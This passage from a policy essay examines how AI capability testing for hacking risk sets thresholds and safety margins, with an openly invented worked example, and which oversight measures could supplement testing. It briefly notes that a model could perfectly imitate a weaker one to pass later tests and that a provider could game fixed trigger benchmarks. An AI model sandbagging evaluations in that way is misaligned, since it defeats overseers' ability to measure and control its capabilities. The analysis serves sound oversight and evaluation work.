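A provider could game fixed triggers by keeping its scores steady on the trigger benchmarks while its model changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

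### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company is about to release the closed model from the token-budget example and plans to let customers fine-tune it. The company's rules require stronger safeguards if the criminal group in the profile could succeed in 70% of attempts at the 50 hacking tasks. All figures here are invented.

| Time | Test, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Result |
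|---|---|---|
| Before release | Shared scaffold | 42% |
| Before release | The company's own scaffold | 46% |
| Before release | Own scaffold, with the model fine-tuned for hacking and not to refuse | 48% |
| Month 4 | Ten preselected tasks, same fine-tuned model and scaffold | 19 of 40 attempts |
| Month 4 | The same ten tasks, newly published scaffold | 27 of 40 attempts |
| Month 4 | All 50 tasks, newly published scaffold | 61% |

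The company starts from the highest result before release, 48%. It plans to test again in six months and sets a margin of 17 points to cover that period:

- 7 points for sampling error, or two standard errors for 200 attempts (treated as independent, which probably makes this figure too small)
- 2 points for cheaper tokens, which may let the group double its budget
- 8 points for better scaffolds, based on past gains over six months.

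The total is 65%, so the company releases the model with its ordinary safeguards.

Four months later, an outside team publishes a scaffold that raises another model's score on a public hacking benchmark by 15 points. The company had decided in advance to run a quick test after any published gain of 10 points or more, so it runs 80 attempts, split between the old and new scaffolds, for about $1,040. The old scaffold succeeds in 48% of its attempts, as before, so the tasks still seem to work. The new one succeeds in 68%. The 20-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could explain it, but it is large enough to justify a full test for another $2,600.

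The full test gives 61%, still below the threshold. Because the next scheduled test is only two months away, the company cuts the allowances for cheaper tokens and better scaffolds to a third but keeps the 7 points for sampling error. The margin of about 10 points brings the total to 71%, so the company must strengthen the safeguards under its own rules. It limits hacking-related requests to vetted customers and stops offering fine-tuning to everyone else.

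A score one point over the threshold is weak evidence, and the company could reasonably pay for more attempts. The rules should specify which safeguards apply in the meantime, because otherwise the company has a reason to keep testing until it gets a lower score. If the company had published the weights, it could only have warned the people who defend computer networks and taken more care with its next release.

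### Gains that no test before release would find

None of these designs would detect an ability that depends on something the tester lacks. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security agencies to include restricted data in tests, but testers who used one agency's data would learn little about what another agency's data would add.

Pre-release tests would also miss what a particular system learns over months of use, the combined effects of large numbers of agents belonging to different people, and what a model could do in a robot that nobody has built yet.

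The same goes for future scaffolds, training methods and teacher models, although a safety margin partly allows for these and later tests can measure them. Later tests would not reveal the extra ability of a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one.

### Measures beyond testing the model

Because of these gaps, Goemans and colleagues want to add other kinds of oversight to model testing. Besides following public channels, developers could monitor how customers use their models, with help from third parties, and share information about attackers. This could reveal gains that no benchmark shows, but not those made by people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

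Companies that build systems around models could be responsible for some of the testing. For example, the company behind a coding assistant that is much more capable than its base model knows the scaffold best and is well placed to test it. The model's developer could help by publishing what its own tests did and did not cover. This would detect gains from commercial scaffolds and tools, but not from a criminal group's private ones.

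Oversight of whole companies would cover how they make decisions, including their internal reporting channels, safety committees and accountability. A company might, for example, require an extra review before it offers a model with much longer reasoning or releases a new scaffold. Governments could go further and require companies to register or obtain authorisation. Such rules could favour established firms or become a formality, and they do little about open-weight models and loosely organised projects.

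For agents that act with little supervision, Goemans and colleagues suggest limits on what they can access, identifiers that show who is responsible for them, and standard ways for them to communicate. They also call for better tests of groups of agents.

Cloud providers could watch for misuse that needs a lot of inference compute by verifying customers' identities, scanning a limited set of activity for signs of misuse, or looking for unusual patterns of computation. Goemans and colleagues think these checks work best together. For example, a sudden rise in computation might justify looking at specific logs if an automated filter had also flagged dangerous content and the customer had no known legitimate purpose.

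Attackers probably would not stand out, because a single $10 hacking attempt would look much like an ordinary programming job. Large campaigns would be easier to spot, unless many legitimate customers use as much computation.

The last measure, societal resilience, aims to limit the harm when someone has a dangerous ability, so it doesn't depend on detecting a gain. The US government's AI Action Plan, for example, would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders. Screening could stop an attacker whether the design came from a better model, a new scaffold or a textbook. But such defenses take time to build, and each protects against only certain threats.

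### Objections to a wider regime

Cost is likely to be the first complaint, because each further gain on hard tasks needs a much larger token budget. A developer can limit the cost by starting with a small test and paying for a larger one only when the result, with its margin, comes near a threshold. Most models won't need the largest test. Even the 750-attempt example costs at most $45,000 in computation at AISI's prices. That is a small sum for a frontier developer but could be a real burden for a small company or a university, which is a reason to limit the duty to the most capable systems.

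Privacy is a more serious objection to checks by cloud providers. Critics have called identity checks incompatible with existing privacy rules, and many customers run confidential work. Goemans and colleagues reply that automated filters could keep only the logs that strongly suggest misuse, and that new techniques may allow checks on encrypted work. They also doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. A regime should not rely on such monitoring until someone shows that it is viable.

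Goemans and colleagues would concentrate on downstream systems that greatly increase a model's ability in areas such as hacking, programming and AI research. This would exclude most downstream builders, such as the makers of language-learning apps, which partly addresses the objection that there are far too many to supervise. The systems that do need supervision are still hard to find, but public leaderboards would reveal some of them.

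The broadest objection is that regulating now would be premature and would spread effort thinly over unproven measures. Goemans and colleagues answer that they want preparation and research, and that governments would be unready if they waited for model testing to fail visibly. This is a good argument for easy steps that developers could take now, such as publishing token budgets and deciding on triggers in advance, but a much weaker one for licensing companies or monitoring cloud customers, where mistakes would do more harm and be harder to undo.
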